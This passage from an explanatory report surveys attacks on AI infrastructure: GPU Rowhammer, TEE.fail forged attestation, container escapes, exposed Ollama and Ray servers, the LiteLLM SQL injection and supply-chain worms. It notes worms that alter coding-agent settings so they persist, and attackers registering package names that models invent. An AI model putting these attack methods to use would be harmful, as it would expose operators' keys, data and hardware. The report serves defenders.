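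The one silent error was enough to gain root access, even with the IOMMU on. ECC logged a successful correction, the program kept running, and the rest of the GPUBreach method worked as before. Detected errors gave a second route to root access, but only with the IOMMU off. The driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after such an error, and 26 of the 94 errors were in places where the attacking program could use the corrupted entry in that time. With ECC on, finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

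The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on. The paper shows this only for the A6000, which the researchers owned. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on, so customers attacking those cards had no ECC to defeat.

### Which attackers and which cards

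A Rowhammer attacker has to run their own code on the GPU. Someone who types questions into the parental-leave chatbot can't do this, but another customer on a time-shared card can. So can a malicious program on a single-user machine, which could use GPUBreach or GPUThor to go from ordinary privileges to root. To damage another customer's data, the attacker must also share memory banks with that customer. For this reason, Lin and colleagues expected Multi-Instance GPU partitions and whole-card assignment to prevent their attack on a neighbour's model.

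The proven cases are also limited to particular hardware. Large AI providers mostly use server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, a server card with HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which has HBM2. GPUThor's patterns also failed on several newer cards, including the L4 and L40, though the researchers searched only 1 GB on each.

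These failures are encouraging but don't prove that HBM is immune. Tests with specialised laboratory equipment had already flipped bits in HBM2 after around 20,000 activations of a row, and error-correction circuits inside newer memory chips can hide single flips from testers. The A100 and its successors can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which would help against crashes. But they use the same class of error correction, so triple flips would still be dangerous if anyone managed to cause them.

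NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026, which OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, summarised for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where customers need higher assurance, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. It says that a driver update alone can't fully solve the problem, and that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. "Limit" is the safer word, because GPUBreach and the silent-error version of GPUThor both reached root with the IOMMU on.

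Monitoring can also miss attacks, because a silent triple-bit error looks like a successful correction and the A6000's counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand. A spike in the counter is still a useful early warning, since an attacker will usually cause many single-bit flips before finding a triple. Lasting fixes need new memory with stronger error-correcting codes or a count of activations for every row. Until then, NVIDIA could make the driver treat messages from the GPU as untrusted and keep page tables away from users' data, both of which Lin and colleagues propose. Operators can stop sharing cards between customers who have no reason to trust each other, though this would leave some hardware idle.

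### Data left behind in memory

An attacker can sometimes read another program's data without breaking the barrier between programs, because the data is still in memory. *LeftoverLocals*, published by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf in January 2024, describes such a case. GPUs have small, fast working areas called local memory, which programs use one after another. Some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read whatever was left there. The researchers used this flaw to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model, even from a separate container.

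The remedy is to clear memory before someone else can use it. NVIDIA's software does this for the card's main memory, but clearing doesn't protect data that is still in use. GPUBreach describes an attack that stole secret keys from an encryption program running briefly on the same card. The researchers filled the free memory with a fixed pattern, let the program run, and looked for pages that had turned to zeros. They found about 100, and the keys were likely to appear in those pages the next time the program ran. Each key stayed in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and the researchers captured it whole in 44 of 1,000 runs.

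### The computer that manages the server

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a *baseboard management controller*. It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and administrators use it to restart the server, reinstall its operating system or update its firmware remotely. It works even when the main processor is off. The operating system can't supervise it, so an intruder in the controller operates below every container and security program on the host.

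In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the controller's management interface could get past the login and take control of the server. The affected machines included the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight GPUs for AI work. AMI released a fix, but server makers then had to build it into their own firmware, and operators had to install the updated firmware. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

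Signature checks don't always stop attackers from installing altered firmware. The security company Binarly reported in September 2025 that an attacker with administrative access to some Supermicro controllers could install altered firmware that still passed the check. Reinstalling the server's operating system would not remove it. The most practical protection for operators is to keep management interfaces on a separate network that neither the internet nor customers' programs can reach, which makes flaws in the login page much harder to exploit.

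### Confidential computing, step by step

A customer on a rented machine can't see whether the operator has patched the controller or turned on the IOMMU. *Confidential computing* is meant to make the customer less dependent on these precautions by running the customer's program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, current versions from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are designed to protect whole virtual machines or GPUs.

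The customer needs proof that the protected area is real before sending anything to it. Details differ between manufacturers, but attestation goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer ties a secret signing key to the processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the customer's virtual machine starts, the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host can't read. It also computes a *measurement*, a short fingerprint of the software that it loaded.
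3. The customer sends a random number. The processor returns a *quote*, a signed statement that contains the measurement, the versions of the firmware and the random number.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement against the expected value, and the random number to make sure the quote isn't an old one.
5. The GPU passes a similar check, and the virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to it.
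6. The customer releases the key that decrypts the model or the data.

If someone has replaced the software in the protected area, the measurement changes and the customer withholds the key. But a quote only identifies the software, so a chatbot server with a bug that shows one user's answers to another will still pass attestation if it is the version the customer expects.

Everything also depends on the signing key in the first step. If an attacker has it, they can sign any measurement they like.

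### Attacks with a device on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such keys. According to SecurityWeek, their TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a server and an *interposer*, a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they built one from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for this kind of equipment were around $170,000. Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks before, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the type in current servers.

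The traffic on the bus is encrypted, but if the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the same scrambled bytes appear both times. An observer can't read the value but can see that it has repeated, and if the repeats depend on a secret key, enough of them reveal the key. Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* reports that recent versions also fail to check whether someone has altered the memory's contents or replayed old ones.

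The researchers took signing keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, recounts that they used an Intel key to produce an attestation quote with nonsensical measurements, which passed at Intel's highest trust level. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the processor's attestation, so with the processor's keys they could, without breaking NVIDIA's chip, run AI workloads unprotected while the customer's checks still succeeded.

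The manufacturers consider such attacks outside the protection they promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. The forum post reports that Intel takes the same position, and adds that updating the processor's internal code can't fix the memory encryption.

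This boundary is reasonable for some threats. An intruder who has taken over the host's operating system remotely, or another customer who has gained root through a flipped bit, can't attach a device to the memory bus, so TEE.fail gives them no new way into a protected virtual machine. But some of the cloud company's staff can open the case, and customers often buy confidential computing precisely so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. Protection against those staff again relies partly on locks, cameras and vetting.

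Forging quotes doesn't require access to the customer's server. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key, and use it to pose as a protected machine to a customer anywhere in the world. Customers can guard against this by accepting quotes only from particular machines that a known data-centre operator vouches for. This works fairly well with a large cloud company, but badly in networks that let any stranger contribute a server, because the stranger has both physical access and a motive. Even in a trusted data centre, an attacker could bribe a technician, which is a risk for a developer whose model weights are worth stealing.

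Better memory encryption is possible. Intel's first protected environments checked for altered and replayed data, but they covered only a small amount of memory. Intel dropped those checks when it extended the protection to the much larger memories of servers.

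## Serving software, containers and gateways

Flipping bits in a GPU's memory takes unusual skill, but the software that runs on top of the GPU often has much simpler faults, such as a control panel with no password. For the parental-leave chatbot, that software includes the container, the inference server inside it and the gateway that passes prompts along.

### What a container shares with its host

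The host's kernel gives each container its own view of the files, running programs and network, and can cap its share of memory and processor time. But all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can expose both the chatbot's container and a stranger's on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

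AI containers also need the GPU, which they can't reach without help from the host. When a container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs a helper program on the host, with root privileges, that connects the container to the GPU and its driver.

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published *NVIDIAScape*, which describes a flaw Wiz had found in this arrangement. The helper ran on the host but inherited settings from the container's *image*, the package of files from which the container starts. Those settings could make the helper load code from the image, so whoever built the image could run code on the host as root. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

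The danger was greatest at cloud services that run customers' containers on shared GPU machines, because one malicious customer could have read or altered every other customer's data and models on the same machine. The attack arrives inside the container image, so keeping the host off the internet would not have prevented it. A developer tricked into running a malicious image on a private machine would have been exposed to the same attack. Wiz demonstrated the escape but reported no criminal use of it. NVIDIA published its security notice two days before Wiz published the details.

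Wiz had disclosed another full escape through the same toolkit in 2024. Wiz concludes that containers alone are too weak a barrier and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes a container this way gets root only on the virtual machine that holds their own containers.

### Servers that don't ask for a password

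Developers often write inference servers for use on one computer or a private network, and rely on that isolation for security. For example, Ollama, a popular program for running open models, accepts connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes one setting, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. An operator might change it to let a chatbot on another server use the model, but the same change can open Ollama to the whole internet.

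Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, instead describe Ollama's interface as public by default. On either account, visitors don't need a password to access an exposed server. Hou and colleagues warn that a visitor can delete models, copy them or use the owner's GPU.

Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines, has a more dangerous interface, which accepts a program from anyone who can connect and runs it on the cluster. Security databases have listed this as a vulnerability since 2023. Ray's maintainers dispute the listing because they intend Ray only for a strictly controlled network and tell users to enforce security outside the cluster. Operators therefore have no fixed version to install.

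*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a criminal campaign that exploited this interface. The attackers sent small jobs to many Ray servers to learn which ones would run them. When a cluster ran the job, they used Ray's own scheduler to start their software on every machine, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid notice, they used only about 60% of the processors and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard, which showed 0%. Rival groups on the same clusters shut down each other's miners. The code-hosting site GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, but they moved to GitHub within days.

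*AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that the operators of established *botnets*, networks of hijacked machines, have also exploited this opening.

A scheduler has to run other people's programs, as the maintainers say, but that doesn't mean it should run them for anyone who connects. A warning in the documentation protects only the operators who follow it.

### A flaw that spread by copying

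A large model often runs as several processes that send each other objects, such as batches of requests. The sender converts an object into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds it, a step called *deserialisation*. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, allows the bytes to include instructions that run during deserialisation. That is acceptable when the bytes come from a trusted program, but a receiver that deserialises a pickled object from an untrusted source may run an attacker's code.

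In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found this fault in Meta's Llama Stack, which accepted pickled objects over a network connection without checking who sent them. They then found nearly identical code in four other inference servers: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files between projects, sometimes line for line, and a vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". The affected connections all used the messaging library ZeroMQ, and Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ.

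The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that carry only data. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA added a check that the sender holds a secret key. Replacing pickle is the stronger fix, because a key check doesn't stop an intruder who has obtained the key. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had no fix.

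Copied code is also hard for operators to trace. A tool that checks a program's dependencies against a list of known flaws can identify a vulnerable version of vLLM, but it can miss the same flaw in a file pasted from vLLM into SGLang, because pasting the file doesn't make vLLM a dependency.

Most recorded flaws in this software are of familiar kinds. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language-model components. It found no new class of coding flaw specific to language models. Code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialisation 22 times each. Unsafe deserialisation was also among the most frequent problems in the developer discussions that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

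Advisories describe mistakes in code, however, so a server that an operator has left open doesn't get one. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, argue that the most severe risks to AI components tend to be open access to expensive hardware, leaked keys and attacks on the model's behaviour, and are seldom the injection flaws that ordinary web scanners look for. This doesn't contradict Shifat and colleagues, who were counting something different. Yang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, also found that common scanners have few signatures for recognising AI software and handle version labels such as "b7824" poorly.

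### Counting exposed services

Researchers estimate how many AI services are open to the internet by scanning for them, but the totals depend heavily on the method. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected machines, for the characteristic page titles, responses and port numbers of 15 products. They found 320,102 public services, nearly half of which were Ollama. The total includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for many things besides language models.

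In results published in January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, counted a cumulative 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. About 36% of them appeared only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. In a separate snapshot, reported in *Ollama Drama*, Censys found 10,600 Ollama servers and sent each one two questions. About 1,500 answered at least one.

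In 2026, researchers at the security company Intruder searched public logs of website certificates for names such as those beginning with "ai." or "llm.", then scanned about a million services (Marr, *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*). They sent the word "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model.

| Scan | Ollama servers found | What the scan established |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, April 2025 | 155,423 | An internet index listed them as public |
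| SentinelOne and Censys, 293 days | 175,108 | They were reachable at least once |
| Censys, one snapshot | 10,600 | About 1,500 answered a question |
| Marr, 2026 | More than 5,200 | 1,652 answered without a login |

Marr infers an upward trend by comparing the last figure, about 31%, with the 18% that Cisco found in September 2025. The comparison is weak unless Cisco sampled in the same way, and Marr's sample contains only servers with telltale names.

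The differences between products within Marr's scan are more informative. Only 92 of about 2,650 installations (3.5%) of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, exposed their workflows, and 24 of about 12,000 installations (0.2%) of Open WebUI, a chat interface, lacked a login. The same search found all the servers, so the products' defaults probably explain much of the gap. Open WebUI normally asks for an account, whereas Ollama operators have to put a login in front of the server themselves.

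The harm a visitor can do also depends on whether the model is connected to tools. SentinelOne found that 48% of the Ollama hosts in its data advertised "tool calling", which lets a model request actions such as searching a database. It considers open servers with tools the most severe risk it found. But the label means only that a model can request tools, not that the operator has connected any.

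The counts for Ray are even harder to interpret. Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers in November 2025, up from a few thousand in early 2024, and acknowledge that some are *honeypots*, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found 365 services running Ray Serve, which is only one part of Ray. Neither figure measures how many real clusters a criminal could take over.

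### One gateway, many keys

An AI gateway usually has a login because it has to check keys. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, stores a company's real keys for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives each application a *virtual key* that works only at the gateway, and the company can set a budget for each virtual key.

Suppose a company runs 50 applications, each with its own provider key and a 1% yearly chance of losing it. On average, the company loses one key every two years. If it moves all 50 keys to a gateway that also has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, the average loss is the same, but one compromise exposes all 50 keys. The gateway reduces the expected loss only if the company protects it better than it protected the applications, or can contain a theft faster. An intruder who controls the gateway can also read every application's prompts.

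In the spring of 2026, LiteLLM had several flaws that put those keys at risk. LiteLLM reported in March that some custom filters had made the gateway copy request headers, including keys in plain text, into its logs, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. After attackers published malicious versions of the software the same month, the company hired outside auditors. Version 1.83.0 then fixed further flaws, including one that let a stranger bypass the login if the operator had turned on an optional login method.

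A more serious flaw was in the standard key check. LiteLLM looks up each incoming key in a database, and in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 it pasted the sender's text directly into the database command. A stranger could therefore send a command in place of a key (an SQL injection), and the database would run it before LiteLLM had decided whether to let the sender in. Clark (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-42208* that the attack could reach the tables holding virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw by passing the sender's text to the database as data, separately from the command.

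Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, recorded the first attempt to use the flaw on 26 April 2026. The attempt came 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which supplies many automated alerts. But LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own project page on 20 April, more than five days before the attempt. Operators who followed the project directly therefore had considerably more warning than those who waited for an automated alert. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, say in *Security Update* that a fixed version was available before the advisory.

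The attacker went directly to the three tables that held secrets. When one request failed, they retried with the unusual capitalisation that LiteLLM uses for its table names, which suggests that they had read the source code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign that they used any stolen keys, so its evidence does not confirm a theft.

Clark nevertheless advises operators to assume that any gateway exposed while vulnerable is compromised, and to replace all its keys. Dholakia and Jaffer say the impact depends on the deployment, and suggest reviewing the database's query history. Replacing the keys is safer, because an incomplete history can't rule out a theft.

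Version 1.83.7 also fixed a flaw in how LiteLLM let users test a connection to an outside tool before saving it (The Hacker News, 2026). The test would run any command the user supplied on the gateway's host. In June, at least six weeks after the fixed version came out, CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. LiteLLM points out that an attacker needed a valid key to reach the test, but this requirement offers limited protection if fifty applications hold keys. Many of the same versions also had the SQL injection flaw, through which an attacker might have obtained a key.

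### Running models at someone else's expense

Someone who steals a provider key can send prompts to the provider, which bills the key's owner. Clark notes that a single stored OpenAI key often has a monthly spending cap in five figures. The thief can also bypass the company's budgets and logs, which would still apply if the thief had only a virtual key and had to go through the gateway.

An open server can let visitors use its owner's paid account without seeing the key. Marr found 518 models on Ollama servers that were wrappers for well-known commercial models, from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the model runs on the owner's hardware instead, the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelOne expects criminals to use open servers for bulk work like spam and phishing messages. Many of the servers are on home connections, which websites tend to trust more than data centres.

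The computing power is worth stealing too. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an NVIDIA A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, eight stolen cards running all month would save a thief about $17,000 to $23,000.

The owner may also get the blame for requests for illegal material, because they would appear in the provider's records under the owner's account. The provider might then suspend the account. Clark recommends checking provider bills for traffic from unfamiliar addresses, which can reveal a theft that left no clear trace in the gateway.

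### Finding flaws and fixing them

Developers have to find a coding flaw, fix it and publish the fix, and then every operator has to install it. This process has long been slow. Shifat and colleagues cite an earlier study of 698 Python packages, in which vulnerabilities often took more than three years to surface and more than half had no fix when they became public. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure through formal vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days, and they found that security reports from AI developers were growing far faster than the formal records. Some AI products also accumulate formal records quickly. Marr reports an average of 1.5 recorded vulnerabilities a day for ClawdBot, an AI agent program.

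AI can shorten the time defenders have to respond. A security fix shows which lines of code were wrong, and LiteLLM warns that, with AI agents, attackers can turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded. Clark observed that the SQL injection attempt required no published attack code, because the advisory and LiteLLM's open source code gave enough information. Lumelsky and Elbaz think that a language model wrote some of the Ray attackers' software, but their evidence, the software's comments and structure, is suggestive but circumstantial.

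LiteLLM has responded by distributing fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. Operators with access get time to upgrade before attackers can study the fix. Everyone else stays vulnerable for longer, and attackers can study the fix early if someone leaks the private version.

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and they have some advantages. They can search their code before releasing it, when no attacker has had a chance to exploit it, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool from Yang and colleagues, uses fixed rules to recognise known flaws in more than 75 AI products. It also has a language model read the source code of servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, to find flaws that fixed rules cannot describe.

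The security company Trail of Bits has helped LiteLLM through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits looked for flaws in the gateway, sorted through reports from other researchers and proposed fixes, which LiteLLM planned to release over three to four weeks. LiteLLM's announcement doesn't specify how much of the work AI did, so the project is better evidence that outside experts can harden software than that AI can do so alone.

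Finding more vulnerabilities makes users safer only if they install the fixes. Marr's team sampled installations of one AI tool, and over 90% had serious known vulnerabilities. These, rather than undiscovered flaws, were the immediate problem for most operators. When the team checked again a week later, someone had found a new flaw overnight, and none of the installations had the fix.

### Which defence stops which fault

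No single defence covers all of these faults.

| Fault | Matching defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can connect to an internal service | Keep the service on a private network | An intruder is already on that network |
| A server obeys anyone who connects | Require a login by default | The login check has a flaw |
| One stolen key opens too much | Issue separate keys with few permissions and low spending caps | The thief spends up to the cap |
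| The code has a known flaw | Install the fix quickly | Attackers know of a flaw that defenders don't |
| A container can take over its host | Give each customer a virtual machine | The hypervisor has a flaw |

Network separation would have stopped both the Ray attackers and the outsider who tried the SQL injection, whatever flaws the software had. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an internet measurement study, recommends that model servers accept connections only from their own machine where possible. If people need remote access, operators can put a *virtual private network* (VPN) or a proxy with its own login in front of the server. Clark gives similar advice for gateways and no longer considers direct exposure to the internet a defensible default.

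Narrow credentials limit the damage from some thefts more than others. Suppose a company replaces one key capped at $10,000 a month with ten keys capped at $1,000 each. If one application leaks its key, the company can lose $1,000 a month instead of $10,000. If a thief copies the gateway's whole database, the company can still lose $10,000 a month, so the gateway needs its own protection.

The value of fast patching depends on where the operator learns of a vulnerability. The table shows the chance that an update day falls before the first recorded attack, assuming the operator installs updates on a fixed schedule and an advisory like LiteLLM's could arrive at any point in it.

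| Update schedule | 36 hours' warning | Five days and seven hours' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 5% | 18% |
| Every 7 days | 21% | 76% |
| Every day | 100% | 100% |

Clark suggests a stopgap for operators who can't update in time, which is to put a proxy in front of the gateway to block suspicious text in the key field. Installing every release immediately is also risky, because attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026, and operators who updated fastest would have been among the first to run them.

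## Software packages and release pipelines

In March 2026, attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM to users without changing its public source code. They got in at a later step between the source code and its users.

A package starts as source code in a *repository*, usually on GitHub, where maintainers review changes before accepting them. To publish a new version, they start a *release pipeline*, an automated system that fetches the code, installs the tools it needs, tests and scans the code, builds a package file and uploads it to a registry. PyPI is the main registry for Python packages, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. On the user's machine, an installer such as pip finds the newest version of the package that fits the user's requirements, does the same for each of its dependencies, and downloads them all.

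An attacker can compromise an existing package by getting a harmful change past the reviewers, tampering with a tool that the pipeline runs, or stealing the publishing credential and uploading a file directly. Some attackers instead register a new package under a name that people might type by mistake. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, and that users create about 700 to 800 projects there every day. Malware in an established package is less common, but people can install it without making a mistake.

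### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes write code that relies on nonexistent packages with plausible names. The install command fails harmlessly unless an attacker has already registered the name.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names appeared again in all ten runs. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, note the package names it invents and register them.

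Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in use in late 2026. Coding agents can also run the install command, see the error and choose a real package. That makes invented names less of a nuisance but doesn't stop the attack, because the install succeeds once an attacker has registered the name. A company can stop the attack by restricting its agents to approved packages, as long as the approver checks more than the name.

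### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many release pipelines run it automatically, often through a GitHub add-on called trivy-action. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some.

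On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and to point 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags at their own code. A *tag* is a label, such as a version number, that points to one state of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it at another. Pipelines that requested a version they had used for months now received the attackers' code. The altered script stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

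LiteLLM's pipeline also used Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) attributes LiteLLM's compromise to three weaknesses. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there as long-lived secrets, and the pipeline didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy. A compromised scanner could therefore read the password for publishing LiteLLM, which it didn't need. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the scanning job could access over 230 secrets.

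The exact route remained uncertain. Boost Security checked a sample of the pipeline's logs from 19 to 24 March and found that the pipeline had installed a clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3. The company thought a developer or another automated job might have run the malicious version from a different source. The evidence that the same group carried out both attacks is stronger. Of the 123 accounts that posted spam under the public warning about LiteLLM, at least 89 had also posted spam under a discussion of the Trivy attack.

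On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub.

### Code that runs without an import

A Python program has to *import* a library before using it, and the library's code normally runs only once it is imported. The malware in version 1.82.7 was in the part of LiteLLM that operates the gateway. It ran only when that part was imported, so it did not run for developers who used only the rest of the library.

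Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM added a `.pth` file. Python processes these files every time it starts, mainly to find other directories that contain libraries, but they can also contain lines of code for Python to run. Any Python program on the machine could therefore start the malware, even one that did not use LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, then sent them to the attackers.

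The malware also had a bug that made it keep starting new Python processes, each of which read the `.pth` file and started another. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how an engineer at the company saw about 11,000 processes severely slow a laptop. The engineer's own project was pinned to an old, safe version of LiteLLM, but a plugin in the code editor had fetched the newest one as a dependency. The coding agent Claude Code first attributed the problem to a runaway session of its own, then helped the engineer find the malware.

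Someone else had posted a public warning on GitHub at 11:48. Boost Security found that the attackers, who by then controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, closed the warning an hour later. Hijacked accounts buried it under 293 comments such as "Thanks, that helped!"

### How long the versions were available

Dholakia and Jaffer say PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and puts the block at 11:25. PyPI itself reports two hours and 32 minutes.

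PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because FutureSearch's investigation log records that the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, more than half an hour after the supposed block. PyPI puts the first report one hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39 gives 11:58, the minute the engineer emailed PyPI, and would put the block at about 13:11. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their machines, because the files were deleted only by then.

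The longer period also explains the different download counts. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither figure is the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times and version 1.82.7 did nothing unless someone used the gateway. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took whichever version was latest.

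Automated builds were especially exposed. If a company rebuilt its chatbot once a week at a random time and always installed the latest version of LiteLLM, the chance that a build fell within those 152 minutes was about 1.5%. The chance was 10.6% with daily builds and 100% with hourly builds.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the attack because its makers had *pinned* its dependencies, or specified their exact versions. Building the image didn't fetch the malicious release, and running an existing image didn't install anything from PyPI. A team that built its own image during the attack without pinning LiteLLM could have installed the malicious release.

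This was also partly luck, because the credentials for publishing container images were in the same environment as the PyPI credentials, and the attackers could perhaps have published a malicious official image. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release to both PyPI and the company's container registries.

### Packages that spread by themselves

Malware that steals a developer's publishing credentials can use them to infect that developer's packages, steal credentials from the people who install those packages, and repeat the process. A *worm* is malware that spreads like this automatically. The worm Shai-Hulud spread through npm this way in September 2025, and a second version followed in November.

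Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) links the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to the same campaign as CanisterWorm, which spread through npm after the first attack and before the second. Three days after the LiteLLM compromise, attackers published malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries. The attack used a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which reached more than 170 packages, including some that developers use to connect to models from the French company Mistral. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the company's infected npm packages didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but that importing version 2.4.6 of its Python package, `mistralai`, on a Linux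 machine started a background program that harvested credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, adds that the malware would then spread to every package it could access.

Mistral traced its part of the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its infrastructure. LiteLLM was not affected by this attack because it sends requests to Mistral over the web instead of importing the `mistralai` package.

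The TanStack attack affected OpenAI through two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify genuine OpenAI apps on iOS, macOS and Windows. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution, so Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June. It found no evidence that the attackers had misused the credentials, reached customer data or altered its software. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is more credible because the company hired an outside forensics firm and disclosed a precaution that was expensive and embarrassing.

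A larger outbreak followed in August, when a worm called ChainDrop infected packages with over two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). That total is based on the packages' normal installs, not downloads of the malware, and nearly all of it comes from three packages with about 150 million downloads a week each. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian summary of research by the security company StepSecurity, lists 444 packages and 2,212 malicious releases. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a package count three times as high, from another security company, Aikido.

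ChainDrop also altered the settings of the coding tools Claude Code and GitHub Copilot so that it could remain on a developer's machine even after the developer removed the infected package.

In September, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a known Shai-Hulud payload had got past npm's malware scanning in four releases. Later that month, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) described a worm in npm and PyPI that started when someone ran the code, not at installation. Developers can turn off installation scripts in npm, which would block the method ChainDrop used but not this one. In October, attackers compromised a release of the npm package from Tensorlake, an AI infrastructure company (Socket, *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack*, 2026).

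### Pinning versions

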